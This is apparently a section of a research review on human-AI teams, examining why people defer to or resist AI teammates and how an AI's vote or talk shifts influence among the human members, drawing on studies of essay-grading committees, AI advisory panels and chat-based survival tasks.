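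Team size may matter too. Georganta (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, ran one experiment with 247 two-member teams and another with 106 three-member teams. In the two-member teams, people trusted an AI partner less than a human one because they saw it as less trustworthy. In the three-member teams, trust did not differ between teams with and without an AI. Perhaps having a human teammate as well makes an AI easier to accept. But the second experiment had fewer than half as many teams, and finding an effect in only one of the two experiments does not show that team size made the difference. The second experiment also measured trust, so it does not show whether anyone gave the AI's views more weight.

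Personality traits such as extraversion or agreeableness might also explain why two colleagues respond differently to an AI teammate. To test this, researchers would have to measure the trait in both people before the task and then record how much the AI changed each person's judgment. Correlating a trait with trust in an imaginary AI would leave out most of what the team needs to know.

### How competent and warm the AI seems

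People can perceive the same AI differently. In *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues (2023) studied how perceptions of competence and warmth relate to three ways of receiving a newcomer. Competence is how able someone seems, and warmth is how friendly and well-intentioned they seem. Psychologists consider both central to how people judge one another. The three ways of receiving a newcomer are reflection (changing how the team works to fit the newcomer in), knowledge utilisation (recognising and using what the newcomer knows) and psychological acceptance (seeing the newcomer as a valuable member).

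In one study, 536 people each watched a video of one of eight AIs, such as IBM's Watson or a robot from *Star Wars*, and imagined it joining a team they knew. In the other, 185 people worked by video call in teams of two or three. After two tasks on their own, they met a virtual teammate called Vero, which a hidden person operated, and did two more rounds of tasks with it. The coefficients below show how strongly each perception was associated with each response after controlling for the other perception.

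| Response to the AI | Competence, imagined team | Warmth, imagined team | Competence, real team | Warmth, real team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Knowledge utilisation | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Psychological acceptance | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

All of these relationships were statistically significant except the one between warmth and knowledge utilisation in real teams. Competence predicted people's readiness to use the AI's knowledge in both the imaginary and the real teams. This is the most consistent result among the candidate predictors, and it comes from two quite different designs.

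The link between ratings of an AI's competence and scores for knowledge utilisation is limited evidence about behaviour. The questions on knowledge utilisation asked whether the AI had expertise that the team lacked and whether it knew more than its teammates. A person who has just rated an AI as competent and intelligent is likely to agree. The two scales therefore partly measure the same opinion, and neither measures whether the team used any of the AI's suggestions.

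The real teams provide a rare measure of how much colleagues differ. Team membership accounted for 44% of the variation in knowledge utilisation, 35% in psychological acceptance and 10% in reflection. Members of the same team saw the AI more similarly than people in different teams did, but more than half of the variation in each response was between teammates, and some of that was random noise in their answers. Teammates could have responded similarly because they talked to one another or because they met the same version of Vero, whose operators followed different scripts with different teams.

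An AI's behaviour also shapes these perceptions. Some of the scripts contained information about the task, some contained only remarks about teamwork, and one let the operator improvise. People rated Vero's competence at 4.14 out of 5 when it gave information about the task and at 3.50 when it did not. But the ratings from people who heard only the remarks about teamwork had a standard deviation of 1.04, so people who met the same AI could disagree about it by more than the average effect of changing what it said.

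Believing that an AI is competent leads to deference only if the belief is exaggerated, and Harris-Watson and colleagues did not test whether it was. *AI, Take the Wheel* shows how people can come to hold an exaggerated belief, because an AI can seem competent for reasons that have little to do with being right. The researchers measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations and checked which ones predicted that an answer was correct and which ones predicted that people chose it. Signs that the AI had understood the question and reasoned coherently best predicted correctness. People's choices were easier to predict from surface features, such as quotations and wording that resembled the question. Evidence tied to the clues in the question was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both.

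### Rank and the power to punish

People might defer to an AI because of the title an organisation gives it. Schöbel and colleagues found this effect with human advisers, as participants gave more weight to a medical director's advice than to that of equally accurate assistants. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, expected a similar effect for AI with a human appearance, but found that people trusted the low-ranked agents more.

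In an air-traffic game, 31 participants each worked alone with a series of AI agents to guide aircraft past a danger zone. They could accept an agent's suggested route, reject it, ignore it or steer the aircraft themselves. Every participant held a two-star rank. The agents wore one, two or three stars and looked like either a man or a machine, but all had the same error rates. The odds that a participant accepted a suggestion were 1.56 times as high with a one-star agent as with a three-star agent (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 1.88). In the statistical model's baseline condition, that corresponds to accepting about 41% of the one-star agent's suggestions and 31% of the three-star agent's.

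There are several reasons to doubt this result:

- After each mission, participants rated whether the agent had seemed like a leader or a follower. The averages for all six agents fell between 3.75 and 3.95 on a seven-point scale, so rank made no visible difference. Some participants did mention the stars in their comments, however, and Gall and Stanton suspect that the ratings reflected performance.
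- The human-looking agents also differed in hair and eye colour.
- The analysis used 8,195 decisions from only 31 people. An ordinary logistic regression treats these as independent, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.
- Ignoring a suggestion or taking manual control counted as distrust, though a busy participant might do either for lack of time.

Gall and Stanton explain their participants' preference for junior agents by power distance, the degree to which a person accepts that those in authority should decide without being questioned. The participants scored low, averaging 2.91 out of 7, so they may have resented a superior's instructions. But the researchers did not test whether participants with higher scores accepted more from the three-star agents, and without that comparison the low average cannot explain the preference. Power distance remains a hypothesis about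 why Ruth and Peter might react differently to a senior AI.

*Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams* (Zhong, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Bath, reports separate experiments on formal authority and the power to punish. In one experiment, changing how the formal authority of human and AI advisers was presented had no significant effect on people's decisions for either kind of adviser. In another, people made worse decisions when an authority figure could decide whether to punish them. Humans and AIs with this power had a similar degree of influence.

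Titles raised an adviser's influence in one experiment, made no significant difference in another and apparently lowered it in a third. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the tasks differed and the experiment in which the title helped used only human advisers, but they give no reason to expect that promoting an AI would make a team defer to it. The effect of punishment is easier to understand, because a person who will suffer for disagreeing has a reason to go along even without believing the adviser, but only one experiment has shown it. Both of Zhong's experiments concern how people respond to an adviser, so they do not show whether one colleague would give in to a threat while another held out.

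The effects of other forms of status, like those of rank, may not carry over from people to AI. *Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?* reports an experiment in which participants made decisions with a human or AI partner presented as male or female. They accepted less influence from women than from men, but this gap did not appear with AI partners.

### A stable trait or a response to the situation

The spread of decision weights in the diagnosis experiments did not show whether deference came from Ruth's disposition or her circumstances. To test this properly, researchers would need to observe the same people with different tasks and AIs.

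Each person in the tutoring experiment worked under five conditions, which allows a rough check of whether people's reliance was consistent across them. If tutors' under-reliance in one condition were unrelated to their under-reliance in another, their averages over all five would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The published figure is 12, which implies a correlation between conditions of about 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for lay participants. Over-reliance was less consistent, with correlations of about 0.3 for tutors and 0.1 for lay participants, but four wrong verdicts per condition are too few to measure a person's over-reliance well.

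People were somewhat consistent, at least within one task and one session, but these correlations, calculated from the standard deviations that Chen and colleagues published, mix a person's stance towards the AI with their skill. One of the five conditions had no AI, and a tutor who is poor at judging praise will make errors on the items the AI got right, whatever they think of AI.

There is more evidence that deference depends on the situation. When the quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* had no answer or were unsure of theirs, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. This happened in about half of all cases, and the AI was right in 73.4% of them. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, but they switched only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed. The share of AI answers that teams adopted ranged from 28% to 86%. The same player could easily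 have seemed willing to trust the AI in one round and sceptical of it in another.

Teams also adjusted to the quality of their AIs. An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it, and teams muted AIs more on topics where AIs tend to do poorly, such as music and spatial reasoning. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Each round had its own theme, so easier material may explain part of the improvement. But a fixed tendency to follow AI would not produce it, because that tendency doesn't help a team choose between two AIs that disagree.

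Teams of experienced players sometimes muted an AI too late and sometimes too early. In 73% of cases, they muted it later than would have been ideal, often after it had already lost them points. When they muted one too early, they did so after a few mistakes, almost ten questions too soon on average.

In the air-traffic game, difficulty seems to have affected whether people accepted suggestions more than rank did. The odds of accepting a suggestion in hard missions were 0.43 times those in easy ones, which lowers the baseline acceptance rate from 31% to about 16%. Gall and Stanton advise caution about this result because hard missions supplied three-quarters of the decisions. Hard missions also had up to eight aircraft instead of four, so participants may not have had time to consider the advice. In the quiz, teams were most willing to follow an AI when they did not know the answer. Difficulty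 can therefore make people rely on an AI more if the problem is a lack of knowledge, but ignore it if they are short of time.

People's own aims may also affect whether they defer to an AI or oppose it. If choosing supplier A would save Ruth weeks of paperwork but make Peter lose a contact he values, Ruth might welcome an AI's recommendation of A and Peter might object. Both might take the opposite side if the AI recommended supplier B. To distinguish these motives from a general attitude to AI, researchers would need to vary whose interests the recommendation serves while keeping the AI the same.

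Whether someone defers to an AI therefore probably depends more on the situation than on the person. People are likely to follow an AI when they are unsure of their answer and the AI seems competent, and likely to resist it when they are confident or have just seen it fail. Ruth and Peter may differ in how often they are in each situation, for example because Peter knows more about machine parts. They would then look like two types of people in every meeting about suppliers, but their roles might reverse in a meeting about something else.

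## What happens to human influence when the AI has a vote

The second claim in the chain is that different stances towards an AI leave the humans with unequal influence over the team's decision. This is easier to examine in formal votes than in free discussion, because anyone who knows how the members vote can work out whose vote changed the result.

### How one person's habit changes another's influence

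In a hypothetical example, Ruth, Peter and an AI choose between suppliers A and B by majority vote. One supplier is better, each of the three picks it 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any member alone.

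A member's judgement is decisive when changing it would change the result. With independent votes, this happens whenever the other two members disagree, which is 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If Ruth always copies the AI, Peter's vote never matters, and if Peter always votes against the AI, Ruth always decides. Either habit also lowers the team's accuracy to that of a single member.

| How they vote | Ruth's judgement is decisive | Peter's judgement is decisive | The AI's judgement is decisive | Team is right |
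|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three independently | 42% | 42% | 42% | 78.4% |
| Ruth copies the AI | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Peter votes against the AI | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

Peter's opposition stops the AI from deciding anything, but only because he gives up his own influence too. Ruth then has all the influence, though she has done nothing to earn it. When she copies the AI, neither human's judgement affects the result. But they are not equally powerless, because Ruth can recover her influence by thinking for herself again, while Peter has to persuade her to do so.

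Copying the AI less often does less damage. If Ruth copies it in a random half of the team's decisions, Peter's judgement is decisive 21% of the time and the team is right 74.2% of the time.

Copying can also be the best policy. Suppose Ruth and Peter are still right 70% of the time and the AI is right with probability *a*. If everyone votes independently, the team is right with probability 0.49 + 0.42*a*, because both humans are right 49% of the time and the AI's vote settles the 42% of decisions on which they disagree. If Ruth copies the AI, the team is right with probability *a*, which is higher once *a* passes about 84%. Peter would still lose his influence, but the AI's greater knowledge would justify the loss. If Ruth always opposes the AI, the team is right 70% of the time whatever the AI's accuracy, so constant opposition beats independent voting only when the AI is wrong more than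 half the time.

People usually talk before they vote, so an AI can change how the humans vote as well as cast a vote of its own.

### A committee of two teachers and an AI

Companies have occasionally claimed to give an AI a vote. *Competent but Rigid* recounts that Deep Knowledge, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, announced in 2014 that an AI would join its board. According to later reports, the AI was only an observer because Hong Kong does not allow non-human board members. In 2016, the Finnish IT company Tieto announced an AI that would attend team meetings and vote on business direction. The paper suggests that such announcements were mostly marketing.

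The researchers tried the arrangement with ten committees, each made up of two English teachers in China and an AI called AESER. The committees met by video call to rank three essays about patience by American seventh graders. The researchers chose essays with similar grades so that the ranking would not be obvious. Each member ranked the essays in silence, then presented their ranking and the reasons for it. After up to 15 minutes of discussion, the members submitted their final rankings separately, and a majority vote decided each essay's place.

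A neural network trained on graded essays produced AESER's scores and chose the sentences it quoted to support them. A hidden researcher listened to the teachers' questions and selected template answers, which the software filled in and read aloud. After about five seconds of silence, he could also have AESER ask a teacher about a difference between their scores. AESER changed its ranking only if it had low confidence in how two essays compared and both teachers agreed to the change.

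Nine of the ten committees ended on the ranking AESER had proposed at the start. In the tenth, both teachers suggested a different ranking, AESER accepted it, and the vote was unanimous. Of the 11 teachers whose first ranking differed from AESER's, seven adopted AESER's.

AESER's ranking already had majority support in most committees before anyone spoke, so those figures may overstate how persuasive the AI was. In seven committees, only one of the two teachers had started with AESER's ranking. Those committees account for seven of the 11 dissenters, so the other four must have sat in pairs on two committees. The remaining committee had no dissenters.

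| Teachers' first rankings | Committees | Dissenting teachers | Dissenters who adopted AESER's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both matched AESER's | 1 | 0 | – |
| One matched, one differed | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Both differed | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If everyone had voted immediately, AESER's ranking would have won in eight committees. Discussion persuaded at most two committees to adopt it. The five isolated dissenters who adopted it made the vote unanimous but did not change the result.

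AESER's vote mattered more than its arguments. It had one of the three votes on each committee. In seven of the ten committees, the two teachers' first rankings differed, and AESER's vote was enough to give a majority to whichever teacher had the same ranking. Without that vote, the teachers would have had to compromise unless one persuaded the other.

An AI's vote can shift influence between two humans even if neither defers to it. The teachers who agreed with AESER had written down their rankings before they heard its ranking, so they gained a majority through a shared judgement. Nine of the 20 teachers matched AESER's ranking exactly at that stage. Three essays can be ordered in six ways, so random ranking would have produced only three or four matches. The study therefore does not show that the teachers' different stances towards AI caused the imbalance.

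### Did the outnumbered teachers conform?

In seven of the committees in *Competent but Rigid*, one teacher disagreed with both AESER and the other teacher. Five of these dissenters switched completely, and the other two moved closer to the majority. One of those two said that she still disagreed after hearing her colleague, but doubted herself when the AI's ranking matched her colleague's. The paper suggests that conformity may explain these shifts.

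AESER had introduced itself as trained on about a thousand student essays, and half of the teachers said this made it more credible. The researchers speculate that the outnumbered teachers saw that data as a crowd of hidden human graders. Dissenters also rated AESER's power higher than their colleagues did (3.57 against 2.43 on a seven-point scale).

These ratings are weak evidence of pressure. Both averages are below the midpoint of the scale, and with only seven people on each side, the gap between them would not be statistically significant in a simple test (*t* is about 1.3). The teachers also gave the ratings after the vote, so some may have rated AESER as powerful because they had just seen its side win.

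Dissenters often credited the other teacher with changing their minds. One said that none of AESER's points had persuaded him, but that his colleague had explained why an essay suited the topic particularly well. But people do not always know what changed their minds. A teacher may find a colleague's argument more convincing because an AI has already agreed with it, and then remember only the argument.

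Switching may also have been a reasonable response to the evidence. In the supplier example, Peter might favour A while Ruth and the AI both favour B. All three are equally accurate, so Peter's judgement and one of the other two cancel out, as in the diagnosis task, which leaves B 70% likely to be the better choice. Peter should change his mind even if he feels no pressure to fit in. The teachers had a similar reason to reconsider, because their colleagues had ranked the essays before hearing AESER, so the agreement did not come from one copying the other.

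The experiment included no all-human committees of three, so it cannot show whether people yield more or less readily when one member of the majority is an AI. *More Isn't Always Better* cites an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which people went along with a unanimous but plainly wrong group of peers in 37% of trials. A teacher who disagreed with two human colleagues about three similar essays might well have given way as often as the teachers did here.

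On committees where both teachers disagreed with AESER, two of the four teachers adopted its ranking, compared with five of the seven who disagreed alone. If majority pressure were the main cause, the lone dissenters should have switched more often. They did, but the groups are so small that one different decision would have removed most of the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the lone dissenters' switching rate runs from 29% to 96%.

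No one can say whether the teachers who switched deferred to AESER, because the ranking had no objectively correct answer. They may have learned something from the discussion or given up a better ranking. Normative influence remains possible, but the results are at least as consistent with people treating two matching opinions as evidence.

### Who should have a vote

All but one of the 20 teachers thought AESER had contributed something useful to the decision, but they were much more divided about giving it an equal vote. Eight explicitly supported this and five strongly opposed it. The others attached conditions or wanted humans to have the final say. Two wanted the AI's vote to count for less than a teacher's, one wanted to observe the AI over a long period first, and another wanted plenty of time to talk with it before each decision.

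One supporter of giving AESER a vote cited its training data, arguing that it had graded more essays than many new teachers. An opponent argued that people in awe of data would already follow AESER, so a vote would give it more power than the humans. This happens when Ruth copies the AI, because its view then gets two votes. If the AI had no vote, Ruth and Peter would tie whenever they disagreed, so Peter could not be outvoted.

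Three of the five opponents doubted an AI could match a teacher's ability. Another said a machine giving different scores would weaken her control over her own teaching. Her objection does not depend on accuracy, so a more accurate AI might not satisfy her. Opposition in the sense of underweighting accurate advice is therefore only part of why people refuse an AI a vote. Some also want to keep authority over work they are responsible for.

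Two of the opponents had taught for more than 20 years and the other three for one year, so experience does not seem to explain who objected. Four of the five came from two committees, so colleagues may have influenced each other's opinions, or something in those sessions may have put them off.

### A check on senior colleagues

Several teachers thought an AI could limit the influence of senior staff. One estimated that experienced teachers' statements carry more than 90% of the weight in a group's final decision. Another said she followed senior colleagues even when she disagreed, and added her own thoughts when she passed the results on to students. One teacher said AESER did not seem afraid to give its opinion. Some senior teachers also welcomed its questions, and one with more than 20 years' experience said it could help with "challenging authorities".

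Giving an AI its own vote could help a junior teacher who disagrees with a senior one. Suppose the senior teacher wins nine out of ten disagreements when the two decide alone. If an AI with an equal vote is just as likely to agree with either of them, the junior teacher should win half. This works only if she votes for what she actually thinks, because if she votes with the senior teacher out of habit, the two of them have a majority however the AI votes.

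The AI could also make matters worse. When it agrees with the senior teacher, the junior one is outnumbered and may find it harder to object. And if the senior teacher is the better judge, a system in which the junior teacher wins half of all disagreements will produce worse rankings.

*Competent but Rigid* does not test any of this. The researchers paired teachers by availability, and most pairs had similar experience. Seniority gave the AI little to counteract in the committee where both teachers had taught for more than 20 years, or in those where both had taught for one year. The teachers also compared AESER with other meetings they remembered, where colleagues sometimes had a personal interest in defending their own students.

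### From template answers to language models

AESER's technology is now outdated. It could not understand speech without a hidden operator or answer a question that its templates did not cover. When two teachers disagreed about whether an essay was off-topic, one of them asked AESER for its view, but it could only list key sentences. Teachers complained that it did not respond to their arguments or follow the discussion, and 11 of the 20 said it was more like an assistant. These complaints are weak evidence of how people would view an AI that can follow a conversation and revise its position.

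*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* used language models that could adapt to what others had written. Pairs of participants described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. Over 40 rounds with randomly chosen partners, the group could develop a shared way of describing the shape without a vote or a committee. The researchers varied the share of AI agents in the group from none to three-quarters.

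| Share of agents | Strength of consensus compared with all-human groups | Who adapted more |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher | Agents, though not significantly |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower | Humans |
| 50% | 14.5% lower | Humans |
| 75% | About 4% higher | Humans |

When agents made up one-third of the group, they supplied 60.7% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. When they made up three-quarters, the group agreed about as strongly as it had with only a few agents, but all the underlying ideas came from the agents. Groups led by humans described the shape with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups led by agents used words such as "triangle" and "square". Measuring agreement alone would not have shown that the humans had lost most of their influence.

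The agents acted somewhat like a voting bloc, because they were copies of the same model. Their descriptions were similar from the start, and the agents changed their descriptions less than the humans did. To test the effect of this, the researchers told agents in some groups to keep their own wording. Consensus in those groups was 9.6% weaker than in groups with ordinary agents, but the agents' influence on the ideas more than doubled relative to their influence on the words. Agents told to adopt more of their partners' wording had less influence on the ideas, and consensus did not change significantly.

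A smaller, weaker version of the model also had less influence. When a third of the members used it, consensus was about as strong as in the groups with only a few agents. This is some reason to expect a modern AI teammate to influence its colleagues more than AESER did. But there is no right way to describe an abstract shape, and people lose little by adopting someone else's wording. A teacher who has to defend a ranking, or a manager who has to sign a contract, may be harder to sway.

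This experiment is useful evidence on the chain because the researchers varied the share of agents, and human influence changed with it. It does not show whether the humans who adapted most readily to the agents gained or lost influence over the other humans.

### Outvoted by two AIs

Two humans can outvote a single AI if they agree. Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite situation, in which one person had two AI teammates and all three had an equal vote. According to Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You* (2025), 175 engineering students each worked through 30 bridge-design problems with AIs called Alex and Taylor. All three members proposed the next change to the bridge and then voted separately on the proposals. The team made the change the majority chose and saw whether the outcome was good or bad.

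When one person and two AIs decide by majority vote, the person's vote is decisive only if the AIs disagree. If all three choose between two options and are independently right 70% of the time, the AIs disagree in 42% of decisions. If the AIs run on the same model and always agree, the person has no power over the result despite holding a third of the votes.

Hu and colleagues varied how well the AIs performed and whether they outvoted or agreed with the person. People who lost a vote did not show strong negative emotions if the team's choice turned out well. A published summary of the Psychology Today article makes the broader claim that people stayed emotionally neutral when AIs outvoted them, and contrasts this with the conflict typical of human teams. The narrower claim is safer, because people may accept being overruled when they can see that the decision worked. Most real teams do not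 learn so quickly who was right, and some, such as a committee that ranks essays, may never learn.

Changes in participants' self-confidence did not consistently match whether the team's choice was better or worse than their own. This matters for a team that votes repeatedly, because people need to learn from the results when to defend their own choice and when to defer. According to the Psychology Today summary, people became more confident after poorly performing AIs outvoted them. That could be sensible if their own proposals were better, but it would be a problem if they also became more confident when their proposals were worse.

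Even one low-performing AI could make the team significantly worse. In the supplier example, this can happen even if the other members do not change. If one of three voters is right only 40% of the time and the other two are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 65.8% of the time, so the team would do better to let one of the more accurate members decide alone. People could ignore the weak member if it only gave advice, but its vote settles every decision on which the other two disagree. The bridge designers chose among several proposals, so these percentages illustrate the problem but do not predict their results.

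With only one human in each team, the experiment cannot show how influence moves between human colleagues.

### Agreement among several AIs

Several AIs can also sway a person who has the only vote. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Japanese participants made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. They predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to see their partner again. They gave an answer, read each AI's prediction and explanation, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time, and people's first answers were right about 64% of the time.

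Agreement among the advisers made people more likely to switch to the majority's answer, but adding more advisers generally did not. The table shows what people did when they initially disagreed with the majority of a three-AI panel. The first two columns of results are 100% minus the published rates of keeping a right answer.

| Task | Gave up a right answer when all three AIs were wrong | Gave up a right answer when two of three were wrong | Adopted a right answer when all three AIs were right | Adopted a right answer when two of three were right |
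|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 59% | 37% |

Some increase is justified, because agreement is evidence that the AIs are right. If three independent AIs are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time and a two-to-one majority is right 70% of the time. However, the researchers had trained these AIs on the same cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent AIs. In the reoffending and dating tasks, people followed a unanimous panel at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

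A single dissenting AI made people clearly less likely to switch to the majority's answer in two of the tasks. With a panel of five, people who disagreed with the majority about reoffending switched 67% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 38% of the time when one AI dissented. In the dating task, the rate fell from 65% to 42%. In the income task, it fell from 88% to 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

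Dissent did not always help people decide well. When a panel of five AIs split three to two, people became less confident and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones. This may be why five AIs brought no more benefit than three in the income and dating tasks, although people were more accurate with three than with one. In the income task, accuracy was about 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three.

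The researchers attribute the effect of agreement to a mixture of counting opinions and conformity. Some participants said they felt pressure to go along with the majority, while others said they used it only as a signal. But on a scale from 0 to 6, the average rating of pressure from the AIs was between 1.1 and 1.6 in every condition. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, and those who thought the AI more intelligent switched more in two. About one of these 18 correlations would be significant by chance. Giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone did not make people switch more. Most of the influence therefore looks informational, though few people may notice or admit giving in to pressure.

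A group of AIs can influence someone even when its members disagree. UNIST's *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants reported their opinions five times as they interacted with a group of AIs. In informative tasks, a united AI majority changed opinions fastest and most. A persistent minority had less influence at first but sometimes produced slower, deeper changes. A single vote at the end of a short meeting would not show those slower changes.

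A single AI may be as persuasive as a group of people if it gives reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, asked people in Russia to judge moral dilemmas after hearing answers that conflicted with the usual view. The answers came either from six actors who all agreed with each other on a video call, or from a hidden person posing as an AI. This AI gave some participants only its answer and gave others a sentence or two of ethical reasoning as well. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, people scored 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that did not.

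The large gap between the two AI conditions shows that reasons matter even when the adviser has no allies. The comparison with humans is less clear, because the actors gave fixed answers without the same kind of reasoning. A human majority that argued its case might have influenced people more. Each session also had only one real participant, so the study could not show whether an AI's reasons would persuade one colleague and leave another outnumbered.

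## How an AI teammate changes talk, cohesion and performance among the humans

Many teams never take a formal vote. Ruth, Peter and the AI might simply discuss the two suppliers until one seems the obvious choice. Members then gain influence by talking the most, having others build on their ideas, or steering what the group thinks about. Peter can lose influence if his point about delivery times scrolls out of view under a long message from the AI, if Ruth replies to the AI instead of him, or if the group moves on to price because the AI brought it up.

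### Who does the talking

Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, gave 179 undergraduates a classic survival exercise. Each team imagined a crash-landing on the moon or in a frozen wilderness and had 20 minutes to rank 15 salvaged items, such as matches and a compass, by usefulness. The 37 control teams had three students each, and another 37 teams had two students and an AI running on GPT-4. Everyone typed in a chatroom under a random nickname, so students could tell which teammate was the AI only from its writing.

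The researchers analysed the chats with Group Communication Analysis (GCA), which measures how each message relates to the ones before and after it. Software represents the meaning of each message as a set of numbers, then calculates how similar the message is to the speaker's other messages and to those of other members. GCA gives each member six scores, including responsivity and social impact. If Peter writes about delivery times and Ruth's next message is also about delivery times, her responsivity score and his social impact score both rise.

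| GCA score | What it captures | AI | Students with an AI | Students without an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Sending more or less than an equal share of messages | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Internal cohesion | Similarity to one's own earlier messages | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Overall responsivity | Responding to what others have said | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Social impact | Getting others to respond | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
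| Newness | Adding information instead of echoing it | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Communication density | Conveying information concisely | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The AI sent about 40% of its team's messages and each student sent about 30%, which fits the participation scores. The AI also repeated itself more than its teammates did and used more words to say less. GCA's developers call this pattern "socially detached", meaning very active but mostly following one's own line of thought. In one case, the AI took a student's closing remark of "fire", slang for excellent, literally and replied that fire could not burn on the moon.

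The comparison between students with an AI and students without one matters more for Ruth and Peter. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the six scores, so the experiment gives no clear sign that the AI made people quieter, less responsive or less able to get a response. But the responsivity score includes replies to the AI as well as to people, so it could stay the same even if the two students replied to each other less.

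Words about social interaction made up 12.6% of the text from students with an AI teammate and 9.6% from students without one. Choi and colleagues conclude that people took on a more social role when an AI was present. However, their test treated more than 2,600 pieces of text as independent, although only 216 team members, including the AIs, wrote them, so the difference looks more certain than it is.

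*Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, the source of the earlier finding that words are less evenly divided in teams with an AI, evidently analyses the same experiment. It comes from the same research group, has the same numbers of control and mixed teams, and cites an earlier paper for the details. Since both papers analyse the same conversations, their agreement is not a replication.

The index of inequality in that paper runs from 0, when everyone contributes equally, to 1, when one member contributes everything. In a team of three, an index scaled this way equals the largest share minus the smallest. The index for words averaged 0.64 in teams with an AI and 0.39 in teams without one. The index for turns averaged 0.20 with an AI and 0.28 without, so turns were if anything slightly more equal in teams with an AI (*p* = .06).

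Most of the inequality in words could come from the AI's long messages, which averaged about 31 words, while people's averaged 8 or 9. With those averages, the AI would write about 70% of the words in its team, and the index would be about 0.55 even if the two students split the rest equally. To find out whether an AI widens the gap between people, researchers would have to leave out its words and compare only the students.

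### Whose ideas the team picks up

A member who talks a lot may still be ignored, so *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* also measured uptake, meaning whether a member's ideas reappear in what others say. One score measures how similar in meaning a message is to the next four messages, excluding any by the same speaker. It subtracts the similarity expected because everyone is discussing the same 15 items. The other score is based on phrases of agreement, such as "that sounds great", in the next three messages. An agreement counts as 1 in the first message, 0.7 in the second and 0.49 in the third.

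People's messages scored higher than the AI's on both measures, averaging 0.11 against 0.05 for shared meaning and 0.84 against 0.25 for agreement. There are several problems with concluding from this that the students ignored the AI.

The AI often expressed agreement with the students, which raised their scores, but only the students could agree with the AI. Part of the gap between the students' scores and the AI's may therefore reflect the AI's agreeable style. The measures also failed a check on conversations that the researchers generated with a language model. In these conversations, two speakers ignored a third speaker's ideas, but all three received similar uptake scores. The speakers often repeated an idea to dismiss it, and the software counted a casual "yeah" as agreement.

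More importantly, a team can adopt an idea without discussing it. If the AI ranks oxygen first and both students move on to water, the AI has decided oxygen's rank, but no uptake is recorded. The paper suggests that this may have happened often, because people accepted the AI's contributions with little discussion and discussed each other's more.

Choi and colleagues found examples of this in the chats. The AI proposed ways to sort the items, set priorities and repeatedly asked for agreement, while students in many teams answered briefly and went along with it. Once students recognised the AI, they increasingly treated it as a secretary and asked it to repeat or reorder the list. They also asked it to confirm whether an item was important. An assistant that keeps the list can shape the decision, particularly if nobody else is keeping track.

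The researchers conclude that students reasoned less for themselves and deferred more to the AI. This fits the everyday meaning of deference. However, the analysis does not compare the quality of the AI's suggestions with the students' own, so it does not show that students gave the AI more weight than its accuracy warranted. It also does not show whether one student deferred more than the other. A questionnaire before the task asked about AI use, but neither paper relates the answers to what individual students did, so the papers do not test whether different stances towards the AI gave one student more influence.

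Other evidence suggests that people's replies are a poor guide to whether they follow an AI. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams that worked with the same AI over five weeks. Students expressed agreement less in replies to the AI than in replies to one another, and used less social language and fewer exclamation marks. People express agreement partly for social reasons, such as encouraging a colleague to keep contributing, and students may see no need to encourage software. Peter could therefore receive more praise than the AI and still have less effect on the decision.

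### Feeling less valued

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), from the same research group, reports harm to relationships between people. Graffius (2026), a consultant, describes the experiment in a review, *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. Sixteen teams of two undergraduates and an AI, and 17 teams of three undergraduates, had 18 minutes to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue and received new information partway through. The AI ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and always had the same persona, named Clever Lamarr.

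The task, model and number of teams all differ from those in the survival experiment, so this appears to be a separate set of conversations. The AI still behaved similarly, talking the most, repeating itself the most and adding the least new information. Students who worked with it were less responsive to each other and reported a lower sense of belonging and lower status. The more an AI dominated the conversation, the less valued its teammates felt. The effects appeared early in the session.

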